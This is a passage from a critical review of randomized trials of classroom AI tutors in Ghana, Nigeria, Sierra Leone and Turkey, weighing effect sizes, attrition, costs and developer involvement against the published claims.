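The trial was also not independent of the tutor's developer. Rising Academies built the tutor, ran the schools and employed Horne-Robinson. The paper lists Owen Henkel under the University of Oxford, but Anthropic's case study identifies Henkel as a product manager at Rising Academies. The case study also credits the result to researchers from Oxford and J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials. One of the paper's four authors worked for J-PAL's North American office, but this description makes the trial sound more independent than it was.

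The figures could still be right, but Rising Academies had the motive and the authority to make sure the sessions took place, and its staff made frequent monitoring visits, according to the AEA RCT Registry entry. A government school would probably get much less attention.

### The hour in study hall

Both groups had the same mathematics lessons, and the comparison pupils had study hall without Rori. The paper does not describe what they did there. If they read or did homework in other subjects, the Rori pupils got up to an hour more mathematics a week, or perhaps 25 hours over the trial after allowing for holidays. The researchers describe the programme as "extra math instruction".

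Extra practice could plausibly account for the whole gain. In Uttar Pradesh, about 17 more hours of supervised practice on Khan Academy raised scores by 0.33 SD, with no chatbot involved. The tests and pupils were different, but 0.36 SD is not obviously more than ordinary practice software would have achieved in the same time. Adam and Lester add that immediate feedback, structured lessons or the novelty of the tool could explain results like this one. Henkel and colleagues did not examine whether pupils who spent longer on Rori learned more.

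The researchers defend the comparison with ordinary schooling by arguing that alternatives such as longer lessons, smaller classes or human tutors cost too much. That is reasonable for a head teacher with a free period and no money for tutors. But a photocopied sheet of sums costs very little, and the trial had no group that spent the hour on one. It also had no group using Rori with multiple-choice answers, which would have shown whether the AI added anything to the lessons.

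### What it costs and what it needs

Henkel and colleagues say a year of Rori could cost $5 per pupil after start-up costs. They mention the AI service, phones and mobile data as costs but don't give a breakdown. The figure probably leaves out the supervising teacher and the staff who make monitoring visits. A gain of 0.36 SD for $5 comes to nine learning-adjusted years per $100, well above the 3.6 for phone tutoring. With the worst-case gain of 0.19 SD and a cost of $10, the result would be 2.4.

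Phones could easily account for that second $5. If five pupils shared a $50 phone that lasted two years, the phone alone would cost the school $5 per pupil a year. Sharing is therefore important for keeping the cost per pupil down, and Horne-Robinson said that getting many pupils to use the same phone was one of the problems still to solve in government schools.

Text messaging keeps data costs down. Henkel told Anthropic that people in the regions where Rori operates often buy mobile data in small amounts, perhaps a gigabyte for a dollar, which video lessons would soon use up. Many also cannot download apps, because app stores require a credit card or bank account. The developers of a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone chose WhatsApp for similar reasons. According to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools* (2023), WhatsApp works better on a poor network than a website that needs a steady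 connection, and most of the teachers already knew how to use it.

A WhatsApp tutor still needs a smartphone and a data connection, unlike a voice call or Malawi's tablets. Pupils also have to read the lesson and type a reply. Rori is meant for upper primary and junior high school, but many children of that age in the region cannot read a simple text, and they are often the furthest behind in mathematics. Rising Academies plans to add voice and African languages. Voice would help these pupils but use more data.

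### Later trials and wider use

Rising Academies and the University of Ghana designed a pilot for 2025 to find out whether Rori works in schools that Rising does not run. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes a plan for 24 schools. The researchers recruited 17, with about 2,500 pupils in grades 6 to 9. Eight of the schools belonged to Rising, four were other low-cost private schools and five were government schools. The Ghana Education Service, which runs the government schools, helped with recruitment.

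According to AEA RCT Registry's *Pre-analysis plan for AEA Registry* (2024), each school got a locked cage for its phones, and the mathematics teachers of the Rori classes were to have three days of training. The pupils would use Rori for at least an hour a week from February to May. The researchers improved on the first trial by taking their questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test, and by planning to account for having assigned whole classes.

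The pilot was too small to settle whether Rori works. It had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.49 SD, but only about an even chance of detecting one of 0.36 SD. The researchers have not published its results. They designed the pilot mainly to test whether ordinary schools would keep the sessions going without close oversight.

A grant round in September 2025 funded a much larger trial. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a lottery among classrooms in 45 Ghanaian schools of different types, with about 8,100 pupils. The researchers say they will apply lessons from the pilot about "contamination control", which means keeping comparison pupils from getting the programme too. Contamination may have been a problem in the pilot's government schools, where classes with and without Rori shared a building. The larger trial has no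 reported results yet.

Rori has spread beyond the schools in the trial. Anthropic says it has reached more than 150,000 pupils in countries including Ghana, Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda. Many of them use it at home, where no trial has tested it. Pupils may persist less there. Levonian and Henkel found that pupils finished 60 percent of the mindset chats in supervised classrooms, but 39 percent after the public launch.

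Ghana's government has so far focused its national AI effort on helping teachers prepare lessons rather than on tutoring students. In October 2025 the education ministry introduced lesson-preparation apps for teachers in all 712 senior high schools, according to Graphic Online's *Ghana, AI*, an opinion piece by an investor in educational technology. The World Bank's *The future is Africa* lists "WhatsApp-based tutors in Ghana" among the finished or ongoing pilots the bank supports. It gives no results and does not name the tutors, so it is unclear whether Rori is one of them.

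The 45-school trial should give any ministry considering buying Rori a far more reliable estimate of its effect than the first 11 schools did. However, J-PAL's description does not mention any other mathematics practice for the comparison classes. Unless they get some, even a clear gain would not show whether pupils needed the tutor or just another hour of mathematics a week.

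## An after-school chatbot programme in Nigeria

For six weeks in June and July 2024, the World Bank ran after-school English sessions in Benin City, in southern Nigeria, for first-year senior secondary pupils, who were about 15 years old. The pupils used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The language model wrote the explanations and exercises, whereas pupils who used Rori in the Ghana trial worked through lessons that people had written.

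De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, report a gain of 0.31 SD. The first announcement, World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*, called this "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". Owen Henkel, who led the Ghana trial, questioned that claim before the full paper came out, in a podcast episode by Hills and Henkel, *Is two years of learning possible in six weeks with AI?*

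### A session in the computer lab

About 30 pupils stayed after school and sat in pairs, with one computer per pair. The teacher introduced the topic the class was covering that week in ordinary English lessons, such as synonyms and antonyms or the argumentative essay. Each pair then gave Copilot an opening prompt from their guide.

At a seminar on the study, De Simone, Barron and Tiberti (2025) read out one of these prompts. In it, the user is a first-year pupil in Benin City who wants to write a short story, and Copilot is to act as an English tutor. Copilot should explain, set a question or exercise, and wait for the reply. It should praise a correct answer and give a hint after a wrong one, and may give the solution only after a second wrong answer. María Barron, who wrote the prompts, had put less emphasis on hints in an earlier version and found that Copilot gave away too much.

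After the opening prompt, each pair could ask anything about the topic. The teacher walked around the room, kept pupils on the subject, suggested prompts to those who were stuck, and warned the class that Copilot could make things up. The session ended with a short discussion of what pupils had learned and found difficult.

Only the prompt made Copilot behave like a tutor. The software didn't stop pupils from asking it to write the whole story, so the programme relied on teachers to notice. The paper does not analyse the conversations, so we don't know how often pupils did this, or how often Copilot gave away answers or made mistakes.

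### Teachers, monitors and power cuts

About 45 teachers took a three-day training course. On the first day, they discussed their fear that AI would replace them and learned the basics of how it works. On the second day, they went through the prompts and acted out a session. On the third, they planned for failed connections and cancelled sessions. Some taught chemistry or mathematics, not English. Their job was to supervise, and Barron called them "orchestra conductors".

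Monitors recorded attendance, engagement, and how well the power and internet worked at each session. The research team used the monitors' reports to correct problems during the six weeks, such as pupils using the wrong prompt.

The computer labs had no internet before the programme, and many had no working set of computers, so the World Bank donated more than 200 of its old ones. Power and internet connections often failed, but pupils could still use the chatbot for most of the sessions. Floods, teachers' strikes and after-school jobs kept some pupils away, and the programme provided snacks and meals to encourage pupils to stay. According to the World Bank, many pupils had never used a computer, and pupils spent most of the first weeks opening email and Copilot accounts. Slow typists could have spent much of a session entering the long opening prompt, so the team saved it on the computers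 for pupils to copy. De Simone thought this had not worked very well.

### The lottery and the results

The researchers chose nine public schools that had a computer lab or a room for one. Fifty-two percent of the eligible pupils volunteered. A lottery gave 657 of them a place and assigned 671 to a comparison group, which had only its ordinary lessons. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions, or 18 hours. Pupils attended 72 percent of the sessions on average, or about 13 hours.

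The volunteers had scored slightly higher than the other pupils in the first term's exam and slightly lower in the second's, so they were not clearly better pupils. They may still have been keener. *Some better news for AI tutors as a substitute for human tutors* (2025), a mostly favourable post on an economics blog, points out that the results apply only to pupils willing to take part.

At the end, both groups took a multiple-choice paper test written by the project's own experts. The researchers also collected marks from the schools' regular English exam.

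| Outcome | Effect of assignment | Adjusted for missing pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Combined test score | 0.31 SD | 0.27 SD |
| English | 0.24 SD | 0.19 SD |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 SD | 0.30 SD |
| Digital skills | 0.14 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Regular school English exam | 0.21 SD | 0.13 SD |

The headline figure of 0.31 SD combines all three parts of the test, but English was the main outcome. Pupils in the programme unsurprisingly knew more about AI, since the first session covered how Copilot works and what can go wrong with it.

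The school exam is the best evidence that pupils learned more than how to answer the researchers' own questions, because the schools wrote it and it covered far more than the topics taught in the six weeks. Neither test shows whether the gains lasted. According to the paper's timetable, the exam was on 12 July, the day after the last session, although Federico Tiberti said at the seminar that the exam result was especially encouraging because it had not been measured right after the programme.

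### Pupils who missed the test

Only 422 of the 657 pupils in the programme and 337 of the 671 in the comparison group took the final test. The main estimates cover only 654 pupils (52 percent of the programme group and 46 percent of the comparison group), apparently because the other test-takers had no score from the earlier school exam that the researchers used as a starting point.

The missing pupils could have biased the result in either direction. Pupils with better marks attended more sessions, so weaker pupils in the programme may also have skipped the test, which would inflate the measured gain. Comparison pupils had not got into the programme, so those who still came to be tested may have been unusually keen, which would shrink the measured gain.

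De Simone and colleagues corrected for missing pupils in two ways. First, they gave more weight to the kinds of pupils most often missing, based on sex, school and earlier marks. They write that the effects "remain largely unchanged". This is true of the combined score, but the effect on the school exam fell by a third, to 0.13 SD.

The second correction, a worst-case calculation, drops the highest scorers from the programme group until both groups are missing the same share of pupils. In the paper, this lowers the combined effect only to 0.26 SD, which seems too small a change. Cutting the share of programme pupils included from 52 percent to 46 means dropping about one in eight of them, and if scores follow a bell curve, losing the top eighth lowers a group's average by about 0.2 SD. The combined gain would then be about 0.1 SD, and the gain in English close to zero. The true effects are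 probably well above this worst case, but the missing pupils leave more doubt than the paper suggests.

### Who gained

One school, Idia College, had a third of the pupils. Without it, the combined effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Leaving out any other school makes little difference. De Simone and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and doesn't explain why it would halve. The figures imply a gain of roughly 0.6 SD at Idia and 0.16 SD in the other eight schools together. Perhaps Idia had better supervisors or a steadier power supply. The difference matters to a ministry because the average school might gain much less than the headline result.

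Girls gained about 0.38 SD on the combined score, while the estimate for boys was slightly below zero. The estimate for boys is very imprecise because they made up less than a quarter of the pupils. Barron suggested that girls might ask a chatbot questions they would be embarrassed to ask a teacher. However, De Simone and colleagues advise caution, because a girls-only school with low earlier marks seems to have influenced the result. If that school was Idia, the larger gain for girls may just reflect the large gain there.

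Pupils who were already doing well also gained more. Those whose earlier exam score was one SD above average gained about 0.46 SD, compared with 0.16 SD for those one SD below. Better-off pupils gained more than poorer ones, perhaps because more of them had used a computer before. At the Mindspark centres in Delhi, weak pupils gained about as much as strong ones, but there the software chose the exercises. Pupils using Copilot had to type in English, understand the reply and think of the next question, all of which are harder for a weak reader.

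### The chatbot or the extra English

The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial measures the combined effect of 13 hours of English practice with a chatbot, a partner, a supervisor and a meal. The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* acknowledges this: "We cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone." The researchers still think the chatbot played a central role, because other tutoring programmes in the region had smaller effects, often with smaller groups and more hours. The paper adds that human tutoring usually does little unless the groups are very small.

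Extra time with an adult is unlikely to explain the whole result. A trial of after-school group tuition in Delhi found no gain, and some of the supervisors in the Nigerian programme did not teach English.

Extra practice is harder to rule out as the cause of the gains. The gain in English works out at 0.18 SD for every ten hours, about the same as the gain in mathematics from supervised Khan Academy practice in Uttar Pradesh, which involved no chatbot. The subjects and tests were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but a fixed set of grammar exercises might have done as well as Copilot. De Simone and colleagues suggest that a future trial include a group tutored by teachers without technology. Adding a group that used ordinary practice software, with the same sessions, supervisors and computers, would test the chatbot more directly.

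Barron has since emphasised the programme as a whole. In *People-centred AI in education*, an article for Oxford University's school of government, she repeats the claim of up to two years' learning but writes that "the key to success is not the technology itself".

The researchers also argue that the trial underestimated the benefit. Some comparison pupils got into the sessions, mostly in the first weeks, because teachers were unwilling to turn them away, and others may have learned from friends in the programme. Both would narrow the gap between the groups. This is a good reason to think the package did more than the figures show, though the bias from missing pupils could outweigh this effect. It also doesn't help show how much of the benefit came from the chatbot and how much from the extra practice.

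### Projecting six weeks to a year

De Simone and colleagues estimate that each session attended added 0.031 SD to the combined score. A 36-week school year allows 72 sessions, so full attendance would add 2.2 SD at that rate (72 × 0.031). They project a gain of 1.55 SD with 72 percent attendance and 1.2 SD with 50 percent. At the conversion rate behind the "two years" claim, a gain of 1.55 SD would equal ten years of schooling in one year.

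The projection assumes that the fiftieth session would teach as much as the tenth, but the programme had only twelve. The researchers found no sign that the gains were levelling off, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule this out even within the six weeks. The number of sessions each pupil attended was also not random. Stronger pupils came more often, so part of the apparent benefit of each session may be due to their ability rather than the programme.

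Longer trials give little support for assuming that learning gains grow in a straight line. In Rajasthan, the effect of Mindspark on mathematics hardly grew between 18 months and three years. In Tennessee, *One Click Away*, a two-year trial of Khan Academy with its AI tutor, found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The pupils were Americans in remedial mathematics sessions, so the result does not predict gains in Nigeria, but it was measured over a full year, whereas the Nigerian projection extrapolates from six weeks.

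### What $48 leaves out

The programme cost $31,669, or about $48 per pupil. De Simone and colleagues put it among the most cost-effective education programmes, at 3.2 equivalent years of schooling per $100. The gain in English is 0.6 learning-adjusted years per $100 if it lasts one year, or 1.9 if it lasts three. On the one-year figure, the programme is far less cost-effective than phone tutoring or supervised Khan Academy in Uttar Pradesh. It is more cost-effective than Mindspark in Rajasthan, but the two are equal if the adjusted effect on the school exam is the right one to use.

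The $48 per pupil covers training, lesson guides, mobile data, food, and payments to supervisors. It leaves out electricity and school buildings, and it counts only six weeks' wear on the computers. A ministry would have to buy the computers and keep them in regular use for years to get the cost this low. Copilot was free to the schools, so the cost would also rise if Microsoft began charging for it.

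Nearly a third of the money went on developing the training and lesson materials, which other schools could reuse if the programme were repeated. Without this and the other fixed costs, the average cost falls to $27 per pupil, and the gain in English comes to about 1.1 learning-adjusted years per $100.

The paper also claims that every dollar spent would return between $161 and $260 in extra income. This assumes that the improvement in English raises pupils' wages by 14 percent throughout a 40-year working life. The link between test scores and wages comes from Kenya, because the researchers had no such data for Nigeria. The improvement was also measured within a day or so of the last session, which makes it a weak basis for forecasting lifetime earnings.

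### The reproducibility check and what came after

In December 2025, World Bank reviewers San Martin and Sajid (2025) re-ran the code for *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* on the study's data. They report that they reproduced every table and figure that contained analysis, which is good evidence that the published estimates follow from the data. The review did not cover the cost table, and it was not meant to judge whether missing pupils or extra practice explain the result.

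The *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) makes the data and code public, so other economists can redo the worst-case calculation. It also includes the teachers' handbook, session guides and monitoring forms, which would help anyone repeat the programme with a better comparison group.

The researchers have not reported testing the pupils again. A conference presentation in March 2026, also called *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, gave the same results from July 2024. The researchers list several open questions, including whether the gains last, whether the approach works in other subjects, and what happens when a chatbot becomes part of ordinary lessons. Google has since studied the last two in a trial in Sierra Leone, with mathematics lessons during school hours.

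## Gemini in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

Between October and December 2025, Google tested its chatbot Gemini in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Its partner, Fab AI, works on educational technology for the pupils who learn least. The trial covered 48 mathematics classes in grades 7 and 8, with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over. A lottery within each school and grade assigned 24 classes to use Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, while the other 24 kept their usual lessons.

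The classes used a setting called Guided Learning, which Google designed to ask questions and give hints instead of full answers. Kevin McKee, who led the report on the trial, told Meltzer (2026), in *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes*, that companies normally train AI models to do the user's work, but pupils have to do the work themselves to learn. Google restricted the pupils' accounts to Guided Learning, whereas in Nigeria only an opening prompt made Copilot behave like a tutor.

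### How a lesson worked

Before each lesson, the teacher chose an objective, wrote a prompt for pupils to type, and drafted some half-finished questions for the blackboard. The prompt might mention the pupils' grade and country, so that Gemini would pitch its replies at the right level. The lesson then had four steps:

1. The teacher introduced the objective and checked what pupils already knew.
2. Pupils worked on the topic with Gemini in pairs, with one tablet or computer per pair.
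3. The class discussed what they had learned.
4. The teacher summed up the main points.

In each pair, a "driver" typed while a "navigator" took notes and helped think through the questions. They swapped roles the next lesson. The teacher walked around, kept pairs on topic and helped students who could not think of what to ask.

Teachers had one day of training, compared with three in Nigeria, and no coaching afterwards, but EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, stationed a field monitor in each school for the whole trial. The monitor charged the devices, fixed faults, and recorded cancelled lessons and any use of Gemini in the comparison classes. On average, each monitor covered only two Gemini classes, or about four lessons a week. Nine teachers still complained about the internet or power supply. A ministry could hardly afford that much support everywhere. Google gives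 no cost per pupil, so we cannot compare the programme with phone tutoring or supervised Khan Academy on learning per dollar.

### In place of ordinary lessons

The Gemini sessions replaced ordinary mathematics lessons, whereas the programmes in Ghana and Nigeria gave pupils extra study time. If pupils with and without Gemini spent the same time on mathematics, extra practice cannot explain a gain in the Gemini group. Such a gain means that pupils learned more from a lesson with Gemini than from an ordinary one.

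Some classes using Gemini may have had extra mathematics time. The timetable had four 45-minute mathematics periods a week, or 24 hours over eight weeks. Google reports that some classes used Gemini for more than 24 hours in total, and that several used it for "several hours more per week" than the hour and a half it had requested. The timetable had room for only another hour and a half a week, so these classes probably held additional sessions. However, a teacher of a comparison class described giving extra lessons outside school hours, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

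The testing was more independent than in the earlier AI trials. Oxford MeasurEd, a British assessment company, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics from the weeks of the trial, and the rest covered the wider syllabus and skills from earlier grades. Of the pupils who took the first test, 92 percent also took the second, whereas in Nigeria the main estimates covered only about half the pupils in the lottery.

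All the mathematics teachers took the same training before the lottery, so the training alone can't explain the result. Many taught classes in both groups, which makes it unlikely that the Gemini classes had better teachers but also made it easier for the programme to spread to the comparison classes. Although the researchers had told teachers to keep Gemini out of their other lessons, one told a focus group they used it "almost every blessed day" to prepare lesson notes. Another, who taught a comparison class, consulted a colleague with a Gemini class about how to teach each topic. The monitors recorded only two incidents of spillover, both involving a comparison pupil who sat in on a Gemini lesson, but they would not have seen a teacher preparing lessons at home. If Gemini also improved the comparison lessons, the trial understates its effect.

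As in Nigeria, the comparison doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. The Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, work in pairs, lessons planned in four steps and a monitor outside the door. No group of classes followed the same four steps with ordinary practice material. Google describes the programme as "not a technological fix" and says the teachers' part is as essential as Gemini's.

### How large the gain was

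Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, with a 95 percent interval from 0.027 to 0.488. At the conversion rates Google uses, that interval runs from about two months of schooling to more than three years. Google's published range of 1.2 to 1.7 years is much narrower because it reflects only the choice of conversion rate and leaves out the uncertainty in the trial result.

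The trial was only just large enough to detect a gain of this size. When Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga registered it (*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, 2025), they calculated that it had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.257 SD. The trial had fewer than the roughly 2,000 pupils they expected, and its results were less precise than they had assumed, so the effect it had that chance of detecting was actually about 0.32 SD. Statistically significant results from a trial this small relative to the effect tend to be overestimates, because a slightly unlucky draw would have fallen short of significance, so a repeat of the trial would more likely find a smaller gain than a larger one.

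The estimate also depends on how the analysis treats the pupils' starting scores. By chance, the Gemini classes began about 0.17 SD behind. Comparing final scores alone gives a gain of 0.216 SD, which is not statistically significant. The main estimate of 0.258 SD adjusts for starting scores, which is standard practice and usually more reliable. Comparing how much each group improved between the two tests gives 0.317 SD. The comparison classes improved by 0.007 SD, or practically nothing, in two months of ordinary lessons.

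Slightly more pupils in the Gemini classes took the second test, 93 percent compared with 91. According to the trial's updated entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), dropout was not related to the programme, but the difference is statistically significant in Google's analysis. The difference is too small to affect the result much. Even if the extra pupils who stayed were all among the highest scorers, removing them would lower the gain only to about 0.19 SD.

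#### Twelve hours of use

Google reports that 69 percent of pupils in the Gemini classes attended the 12 hours of Gemini lessons it had requested, and that classes averaged about 15 hours. These hours include the parts of lessons led by the teacher. Google estimates that using Gemini had an effect of 0.380 SD for pupils who reached 12 hours.

This figure is essentially the effect of assignment divided by the share of pupils who reached the target:

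0.258 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.37

The small remaining difference comes from details of the statistical model. Like other cut-offs in hours, the 12-hour cut-off inflates the effect of use, because it assumes that a pupil who attended for 11 hours gained nothing. Google also estimated a gain of 0.016 SD for each hour attended. At that rate, 12 hours would add 0.19 SD, half the estimate based on the cut-off. The hourly estimate needs no cut-off, but it assumes that pupils learn the same amount in every hour.

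Google's publicity emphasizes the larger number, and Google Cloud leads with it on a product page. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026), of Google DeepMind, converts it to between 1.8 and 2.5 years of progress. Ghahramani also contrasts the 69 percent with the five percent of pupils who typically use educational software as much as its makers recommend. But the five percent refers to voluntary use, and these pupils were in a timetabled lesson, so the 69 percent mainly shows that teachers held the sessions and pupils came to school. That is still an achievement, since many teachers in Peru and Uttar Pradesh did little with the equipment they had.

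### Who gained

The average hides large differences between pupils, most of which appear only in the appendix to Google's report.

| Pupils | Effect of assignment |
|---|---|
| Grade 7 | −0.08 SD |
| Grade 8 | 0.35 SD |
| One SD below average on the first mathematics test | 0.06 SD |
| One SD above average on the first mathematics test | 0.45 SD |
| Boys | 0.23 SD |
| Girls | 0.31 SD |

All of the gain came from grade 8. In grade 7, the Gemini classes did slightly worse than the comparison classes, and the difference is statistically significant by the usual calculation. However, there were only 16 grade 7 classes, too few for that calculation to be reliable, so the safest reading is that Gemini did not help there. The researchers had planned in advance to estimate the effect in each grade, so they did not find this pattern by searching through the data. Neither the main text of the report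 nor Ghahramani's account mentions it, though it would matter to a ministry choosing which classes should get the tablets.

Pupils who started with stronger mathematics gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD of starting score, with a 95 percent interval from 0.074 to 0.315, so weak pupils gained little or nothing. Stronger pupils had gained more in Nigeria too. Google describes this as a common pattern with new educational tools and suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading are the main barriers for weaker pupils.

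The two patterns may have the same cause. The syllabus covers much the same topics in both grades, in more depth in grade 8, so the older pupils had often studied a topic before. A tutor that mostly asks questions may work better for a pupil who half remembers how to add fractions than for one who has never seen it done. This is a guess, but Google could test it by having Gemini explain more to beginners.

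Reading ability seems to have made little difference to how much pupils gained. The effect of reaching 12 hours was 0.37 SD for pupils at the lowest reading level and 0.41 SD for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is surprising because poor reading and writing was the problem teachers mentioned most often. Pair work may explain it, since nine teachers said they put a strong pupil with a weak one, and the better reader could have read the screen for both. Girls and older pupils gained slightly more, but these differences could also be due to chance.

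### What teachers found difficult

After the trial, Google held four online focus groups, each with four or five teachers of Gemini classes. The teachers were enthusiastic. They described pupils rushing to class, and 12 teachers said they had learned something themselves. One had always told pupils to "put a zero" in a sum and learned from Gemini that the zero is called a placeholder. According to the trial's registration, the teachers would take mathematics tests before and after the trial, but Google has not reported their scores.

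Eleven teachers said that pupils struggled to read Gemini's replies or to write their own questions. Some pupils made mistakes when copying the starter prompt from the board. Three teachers found the replies too long, and two asked for sound, which would have required headphones. One teacher saw Gemini explain the laws of indices in Krio, Sierra Leone's common language, after a pupil accepted an offer to switch languages.

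Gemini also made it harder to teach the class as a whole. Each pair had its own conversation, so when a teacher discussed an example, pupils would object that their tablet had a different one. In a lesson on whole numbers, some pairs ended up studying angles. One teacher described children calling for help "from all angles" and found the class harder to control than in an ordinary lesson. Another, a head of department, said the sessions had put the class behind schedule. These complaints are unsurprising from teachers with one day of training. The monitor in each school would not have solved the problems, because monitors stayed outside the classroom unless a device failed.

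### The conversations

Google recorded all 7,421 conversations, which contained 113,344 messages. If pupils wrote about half of the messages, each pair sent roughly one every seven minutes. That average includes time spent on the introduction and the class discussion, so pupils sent messages somewhat more often while they were on the device. Even so, they seem to have spent much of that time reading, talking or looking for the right key.

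Google then had another of its models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classify the conversations and messages. Weighted by length, 97.4 percent of the conversation was about mathematics. Pupils were trying to understand something or build a skill in 91.4 percent of it, and mainly wanted an answer in 5 percent. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76.4 percent of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2.1 percent.

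Over the nine weeks, the share of conversation in which pupils tried to get answers fell from 25 percent in the first week to 6 percent in the last, or 10 percent in Ghahramani's account. Ghahramani says this proves that pupils "didn't just want answers". But the share may also have fallen because teachers got better at writing the opening prompts, or because pupils stopped asking for answers that Guided Learning rarely gave.

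The low share of direct solutions is useful evidence that the setting worked as Google designed it, even with pupils who had good reason to want a shortcut. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside Google had read a sample. The report describes no human check of the model's categories, and none of the categories records whether Gemini's mathematics was correct.

The researchers also couldn't connect the conversations with test scores, because pupils shared devices and different pairs used the same one from lesson to lesson. We therefore don't know whether pupils who answered more guiding questions learned more, or what went wrong in grade 7.

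### Limits of the trial

Google built the software, co-wrote the evaluation report and analysed the conversations. Its charitable arm and the Gates Foundation helped pay for the work. Fab AI led the evaluation, and the outside tests protect the main result from the most obvious kinds of bias. But according to the AEA RCT Registry, the data are not public or available on request, so other economists cannot examine the grade 7 result or try different adjustments. The World Bank, by contrast, published its data and code from Nigeria.

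The trial also covered only pupils aged 13 or over, because Google did not allow younger pupils to use Gemini in the trial. The researchers planned to move younger pupils to other mathematics classes during Gemini sessions. Where a school had no room for this, they left out classes with many younger pupils. If the plan worked, the Gemini classes were a little smaller during those sessions and some other classes a little larger, which could have added slightly to the gain. Google dropped the age limit for schools in August 2026, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026), so many of the children who can now use Gemini are younger than any in this trial.

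The programme lasted only nine weeks, and some of the pupils' excitement may have come from the novelty of the tablets. The researchers tested pupils at the end of the programme and have not reported testing them again. They had planned separate results for five areas of mathematics, such as algebra and geometry, but dropped these because the test had too few questions on each.

The trial is still large and realistic for research on chatbots and learning. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes it alongside experiments such as a single session in which 572 British university students studied Esperanto and a one-week course for 125 medical students in China.

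### Later trials in the series

Google and Fab AI are running similar trials in other countries. After the Sierra Leone trial, they set up a mathematics trial at seven schools of City Montessori School, a private network in Lucknow, India. The registration, whose title also begins *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, describes 100 classes in grades 8 and 9 with about 4,150 pupils (Valdes Aspillaga, 2025). Half of the classes were to use Gemini in four or five of their nine weekly mathematics lessons until February 2026.

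Google has not published the test scores. Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* gives only an early result from the conversations, that pupils were trying to understand the material nearly three-quarters of the time. That is lower than the 91 percent in Sierra Leone, though Google may have counted differently. This result also doesn't show whether the pupils learned more mathematics.

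A larger trial in the same network covers physics and chemistry in 240 classes, with about 9,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8. Pupils had two 35-minute lessons a week with Gemini, about a third of their science lessons, for 13 weeks between April and September 2026. Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) published the registration, also titled *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, in August, four months after the lessons began. No results have appeared.

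This trial should answer some of the questions left open in Sierra Leone. It includes children as young as ten and has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.144 SD. In the analysis plan for the trial, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman commit to testing whether weaker pupils benefit and whether the effect differs by grade. But the pupils attend a private school network in Lucknow, India, so even a clear gain there would be a poor guide to how much Gemini helps in Port Loko's government schools, where few children read well.

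In November, Phillips (2026) announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that Guided Learning was coming to Google Search and Google Classroom, a platform for schools. Meltzer reports that it will become the default chatbot in Classroom, which Google says has 150 million users. Many pupils will use it for homework, without a partner, a planned lesson or a teacher walking around the room. The trials in this series all test Gemini in lessons that teachers design and lead.

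## Chatbots that reduced learning or went unused in Turkey, China and the United States

Some of the best evidence on how chatbots fail in schools comes from Turkey, China and the United States. None of these places is among the poorest, but the failures matter for poor regions because a school could easily miss them. In Turkey and China, pupils got better marks for practice work or homework but learned less. In Tennessee, almost every pupil tried the AI tutor, but most seldom used it. Researchers discovered these problems through closed-book exams and records of pupils' messages, which a school with few teachers and devices is less likely to have.

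### Practising with GPT-4 in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the term's syllabus. In each session, the teacher went over a topic, then pupils worked through practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' final grades.

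Only the practice period differed between classes. One group had the textbook and their notes. A second group also had a chat program running on OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted to act as a tutor and help solve the problem. The third group had a hint-only tutor, also running on GPT-4 but told to give hints and withhold the full answer. The school's teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, which were included in the hint-only tutor's prompt.

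| Average score out of 100 | Textbook and notes | Plain GPT-4 | Hint-only tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Plain GPT-4 raised pupils' practice scores by 48 percent but lowered their exam scores by 17 percent, or about 0.2 SD. The 95 percent interval for that loss runs from roughly 3 to 30 percent, so the harm could have been slight or severe. Pupils with the hint-only tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than pupils with a textbook. The trial was precise enough to rule out an exam gain from this tutor of more than about two points, or 0.08 SD. The safeguards therefore removed the harm, but the chatbot still added little or nothing to these sessions.

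#### What pupils typed

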